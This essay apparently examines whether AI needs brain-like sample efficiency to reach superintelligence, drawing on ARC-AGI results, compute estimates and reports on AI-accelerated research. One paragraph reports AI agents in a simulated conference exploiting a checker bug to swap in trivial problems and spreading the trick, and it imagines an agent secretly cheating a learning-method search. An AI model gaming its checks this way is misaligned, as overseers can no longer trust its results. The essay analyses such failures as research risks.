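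AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest with 24%, it scored 31.53%, so the two methods solve partly different puzzles. AlexNot's own score and the combined score are both far below the 91.25% that Faisal reports for Yi-Chia Chen's entry in the 2026 contest.

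A related version of AlexNot recovers known equations from short, noisy series of measurements, which is closer to finding laws from first principles. But people chose its basic operations, and nobody has a list of such operations for understanding a contract or a joke. For this approach to work more broadly, a learner would probably have to discover its own basic operations.

### Drives and inborn knowledge

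The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has suggested that evolution's main contribution to human learning was a good set of rewards. People are born with hunger, pain, curiosity and an interest in others. These drives steer a child towards useful experience and supply the early feedback that Sutskever wants for models.

Rewarding curiosity has already helped machines learn. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, random play almost never earns a point, so an ordinary agent learns nothing. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57, which received an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the human score in all 57 standard Atari games, but it needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 40 years of play. Two years later, another DeepMind team did the same with 200 times fewer frames. A curiosity reward made the hard games learnable, but most of the gain in efficiency came from other improvements.

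Knoche thinks rewards explain part of the gap but warns that copying them could take a lot of resources, because evolution tuned them over hundreds of millions of years. Simple drives such as curiosity may be easy to rediscover, but the reward that makes a baby attend to speech and faces may be harder. Byrnes has written at length about designing reward functions but doubts that they account for much of the difference in learning ability.

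Built-in knowledge might help more. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built an agent that assumed from the start that a game contains objects, physical interactions, other agents and goals. It learned Atari-style games about as quickly as people do. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, likewise asks whether AI systems should start with concepts such as space, time and quantity. It suggests that world models alone will fall short, because people also rely on bodily skill and emotion. The difficulty is again choosing what to build in, since assumptions that suit a video game may be useless for office work.

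### Whether saving data costs more computation

Knoche concludes from methods like these that developers can mostly achieve data efficiency by using more computing power. World models use computation to simulate practice, and synthetic text takes computation to generate before a model can train on it. At the theoretical extreme, an ideal learner that considered every possible program, giving more weight to simpler ones, would need very little data but infinite computation.

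Byrnes thinks that the brain uses a much better algorithm than any now known, and that something like "one consumer gaming GPU" would be enough to train a human-level AI and run it at human speed.

The figures for language models mostly support Knoche.

| Method | Saving in data | Effect on computation |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular automata before text | 1.3 to 1.6 times | Falls by about the same factor |
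| Synthetic documents | Roughly 3 times | Extra cost of finding pairs and writing documents |
| Strong weight decay with ensembles | 3.75 times | Rises about 10,000-fold |

But this pattern covers only known methods, so it doesn't show how much computation an undiscovered one would need. It also has exceptions outside language. On a set of robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 scored almost as well as a leading rival from the same amount of experience, while simulating 32 future states per decision instead of 9,216. Knoche accepts that some methods save both data and computation, but expects researchers to run out of them. He gives no strong reason to expect that soon.

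Knoche's argument about the brain's learning rule is better. The brain probably doesn't learn the way artificial networks do, by passing precise error signals backwards through every layer. The biological alternatives that researchers have tried generally work less well on computers. Knoche thinks they are designed for slow, noisy cells that can't easily share information, and graphics processors have none of those problems. If so, copying the brain's rule wouldn't make learning much more efficient. Byrnes, however, expects the efficiency gain to come from the design of the whole system, including how it plans and learns from rewards.

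Byrnes relies more on an estimate of how much computation the brain does than on sample efficiency. Joe Carlsmith reviewed such estimates in 2020 and thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, with a plausible range from 10^13 to 10^17. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in eighteen years, roughly as many as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. The largest training runs of 2025 used hundreds of times as many. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, it is possible to learn with far less data and computation than current models use. This is the strongest evidence against Knoche's view that human-like learning would need more computing power than frontier models already use.

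That much computation would take 180 years on the single gaming GPU Byrnes has in mind, which performs about 10^14 operations a second. His claim requires the brain's useful computation to be near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Memory is a bigger problem. A gaming GPU with 32 gigabytes can hold 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, but the brain has about 1,600 times as many synapses, and training takes more memory than storing the parameters. Byrnes replies that much of the brain's complexity does no useful work, just as engineers describe a transistor with 22 parameters although a computer only uses whether it is on or off. Some of the brain must be redundant, since children who lose half of it to surgery often grow up able to talk and reason, but that accounts for only a factor of two in the 1,600-fold gap.

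Byrnes has not published an algorithm that anyone could test. If such an algorithm exists, even an incomplete version might stand out in the BabyLM Challenge, whose corpus of 100 million words is small enough to train on with a single GPU. No entry has come close to a child's ability. Byrnes could answer that the algorithm won't work until all its parts are in place, in which case small experiments would give little warning before it worked.

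## What superintelligence would require

An algorithm that learned as efficiently as the brain would clearly help in building a superintelligence. The third claim is that some advance of this kind is also necessary. Whether that is true depends on what the superintelligence is supposed to do better than people.

### Faster, more numerous or cleverer

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times our speed, it would do about a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, much as people are cleverer than other animals.

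A system that already has the skills it needs can work at high speed and in many copies without learning the way people do. Speed and numbers can even make up for slow learning. Suppose a model has to handle 100,000 insurance disputes to become as good as a person who has handled 100. If 1,000 copies work at the same time and pool what they learn, each has to handle only 100. Copies of a network can merge their experience by sharing the changes to their weights, which people can't do.

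Pooling works only if there are 100,000 disputes to learn from. If only 40 people have had a disease, extra copies of a model will not produce more cases. To understand such a disease better than human experts, a system would have to learn more from each case than they do. So of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, quality superintelligence comes closest to requiring the efficient learning that models are said to lack. Sutskever describes superintelligence as a brilliant teenager who can be sent to learn any job. That is mainly quality superintelligence, though developers could also copy it and speed it up.

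Superintelligence depends on how efficiently the finished system learns during use, and inefficient training could still produce an efficient learner. GPT-6 Astra trained on a vast corpus, yet it learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in about as few actions as people did. The evidence is less favourable where the data are noisy, as in GPT-6's mixed results on altered scientific laws.

Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the other two. If he is right, a large and fast collective of inefficient learners could build an efficient learner, so people would not have to invent one first.

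### Google DeepMind's four routes

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a demanding standard for artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in a tenth of the time or less, across virtually all fields. The paper defines AGI as a system about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks.

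This standard concerns results, but the theory behind it rewards learning. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed to measure an agent's intelligence as

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ),

summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it, so an environment that needs ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. The agent doesn't know at the start which environment it is in, and slow learning costs it reward. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible program and makes the most of its data. No computer can run AIXI, so every real system falls short of it, and the practical question is how far short an ASI could fall.

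The paper describes four routes from AGI to ASI, which could run in parallel. It lists seven bottlenecks for the routes as a group, so the last column of this table is partly an inference from its discussion.

| Route | Main uncertainty | Bottlenecks that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, data and larger models | How much ability further scaling brings | Running out of good data; money, energy and chips; limits of neural networks |
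| New learning methods | Nobody can predict breakthroughs | Research gets harder as a field matures |
| Large groups of AGI agents | How groups come to have abilities their members lack | Cost of running them; judging work that no person can check |
| AI that improves AI | Progress could explode or fizzle out | Research gets harder; judging the results; waiting for experiments |

One bottleneck, a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies, could affect every route. Another, the "abstraction barrier", is discussed below.

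Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Together these increase effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion. That isn't a realistic forecast, because spending would have to grow almost 10,000-fold, and even starting from $100 billion a year it would end up several times larger than the world economy. But even if spending didn't grow, the cost of a given result would still fall to a quarter each year on the paper's more cautious figures. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would then cost a little under $1,000 in ten years.

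With cheap computing power, a group of AGIs could reach superintelligence even if individual systems stopped improving at about the human level. A million AGIs working at ten times human speed would do 10 million years of human work in a year, far more than the experts in the definition of ASI could do. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would not amount to superintelligence. But they point out that human groups benefit from having members who know different things, while today's groups of AI agents gain mostly from working in parallel.

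Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, suggests that systems trained on human writing inherit concepts such as force and cause but may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. This "abstraction barrier" is the closest the paper comes to claiming that models can't reason from first principles. A model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian knowledge, would probably never reach general relativity. That is a guess, and too little old text survives to check it, which is also a problem for Hassabis's proposed test. The 2026 proofs are some evidence against the barrier, but they mostly combined concepts that mathematicians already had. If the barrier is real, it might keep individual systems near the human level while still allowing groups of them to be superhuman.

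Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current method of training a large transformer and then freezing its weights is insufficient even for human-level AGI. They expect additions such as continual learning to be necessary and regard them as evolutions of current methods. This is compatible with the view that foundation models may reach AGI, if a model with such additions still counts as a foundation model.

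### Whether poor learners could discover a better method

The third part of the claim depends on the last route, which Patel says is how the leading companies hope to fix sample efficiency. For this to work, the models would have to succeed at four steps, any of which could fail: think of a better learning method, test it on small networks, recognise which results will hold for large ones, and have enough computing power to train a large model with it.

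Testing looks the easiest of these, because sample efficiency is unusually simple to measure. An experimenter fixes the training text and sees how low the loss goes, as in the NanoGPT Slowrun contest. Training a network of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, repeated 16 times, takes about 6 × 10^18 operations, or about four hours on a data-centre processor doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. With 100,000 such processors, a company could try 600,000 variants a day.

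Automated researchers do well when they have a clear score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If better learning comes from combining many small improvements, the same kind of search should find many of them.

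A clear score also encourages cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some of the others tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott. An agent searching for sample-efficient learning methods could cheat by secretly using knowledge from a model already trained on internet text. People could catch that fairly easily, but subtler tricks might waste a great deal of work.

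If Gwern is right that human-like learning appears only in enormous networks, the researchers could run 600,000 small trials a day, including one of the right idea, and see them all fail. They would have to persist with an idea that seemed to have failed, which takes judgement as well as computing power.

### Ideas and judgement

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, had them propose projects, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers people published in the same area in 2026. The agents often picked the same problems as people and gave similar reasons for working on them, but much less often proposed the same concrete approach. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI proposals fell furthest behind on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

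This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that models will come up with a learning method people have missed. But the reviewers were only predicting success, and experts can be wrong about unusual ideas. Before OpenAI's models multiplied numbers in fewer than n log n steps, most would have rejected a proposal to do it. An automated search for learning methods would also need only one good idea among thousands of bad ones, if it could identify the good one.

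In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested that ability by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the researchers estimated that people would agree 77% of the time. With so few pairs, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Models had become much better at mathematics and programming since the first test, but had not measurably improved on this one.

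Running many copies of one model doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same errors. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 60% of the time when their errors are identical.

An internal Anthropic experiment is more encouraging. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, it tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude's result rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. A company can more easily train a model to choose the next step than to choose what to work on for a year, because the decision is smaller and feedback comes sooner. Small decisions can still go wrong, as they did in Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI.

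### Computing power as a limit

Faster researchers still have to wait for their experiments. In a simple model, with the supply of computing power fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to

(speed of the researchers)^a,

where *a* is between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more that experiments hold things up. Estimates of *a* differ widely. Anthropic suggested that its staff would have to speed up about ten times more than it had observed for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which takes this to mean a speed-up of about 40 times, argues that about five times would be enough.

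In this model, Redwood Research's guess implies that *a* is 0.43, and the fortyfold figure implies 0.19. If AI did all the research and worked 1,000 times as fast, progress would speed up 20-fold with the first value and less than fourfold with the second. Choosing better experiments could help in either case, because a researcher who asks the right question needs fewer of them, which makes good judgement more valuable when computing power is scarce.

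This limit might constrain research on sample efficiency less than it constrains most other AI research, because the early experiments use little text. But methods that save data often take more computation, as the ensembles of Kim and colleagues did, and researchers eventually have to test them on a frontier-sized model. A company can run only a few experiments of that size at a time, however many automated researchers it has.

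### How much AI has sped up AI research

The most thorough outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

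The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

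METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That would make the fortyfold figure look much too high, unless Anthropic's staff have become dozens of times more productive. But researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, and that they saw only "signs of life".

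Outsiders can't check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its analysis of bottlenecks was among the redactions. He adds that someone looking only at the public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace. The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released.

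Measures of how much work AI does are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that each researcher's output has therefore more than doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the company presumably handed over the easiest work first.

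Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the recent gains. The situation may have changed since October, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index measured over a long period.

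### Whether the acceleration will compound

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing,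 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether research keeps accelerating depends largely on how quickly it gets harder. Suppose the next doubling of the pace takes 12 months. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, each takes half as long as the one before, so the waits are 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and their total never exceeds two years. If each doubling requires 2.5 times as much progress as the last, the waits grow to 15 months and then 19. The waits get shorter only if each doubling requires less than twice as much progress as the last, and we can't tell from one doubling at one company whether that is the case.

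Genewein and colleagues think the increasing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of growth in effective computing power, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months. This assumes the artificial researchers are as good as people at every part of the job, including the judgement that TASTE measures.

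### Whether efficient learning must come first

The case that scale is enough rests partly on what large groups of current models have done. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem within days, after experts had failed for decades. A company that could solve such hard problems in most fields would have a superintelligence by almost anyone's standard, no matter how many tokens its models had trained on.

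There is also a theoretical argument that learning to predict data from many different sources pushes a network towards a general method of working out which source it faces. Genewein and colleagues cite research suggesting that, with a large enough network and broad enough data, this kind of training could in principle approach the ideal predictor that AIXI relies on. Training by gradient descent would still be inefficient, but the trained network would learn efficiently from its context. ARC-AGI-3 may show an early stage of this. Genewein and colleagues call such arguments incomplete, and the theory doesn't establish how much data or computing power would be needed.

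People who think a new method must come first can answer that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In medicine or politics, 10,000 agents would produce 10,000 proposals and have no quick way to find the best. Real trials take time and yield little data, so the agents would have to learn a lot from each trial. Their notes might not hold everything they learned, and adding more agents would not remove a blind spot they all shared. This objection seems right for a system that is supposed to be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, since much of that work depends on scarce evidence.

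Superintelligence could require efficient learning and still arrive soon, if inefficient models turn out to be good enough researchers to find the method before people do. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, despite his doubts about sample efficiency.

Forecasters who follow the same evidence still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo how likely it was that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said around 20%, and Kokotajlo said more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

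Small experiments might give an early sign that Kokotajlo is right. If automated researchers found a method that needed a hundredth of the usual text, and the reduction held as the networks grew, it would be much harder to argue that efficient learning requires a human discovery. Most reductions measured so far in language pretraining are less than tenfold.
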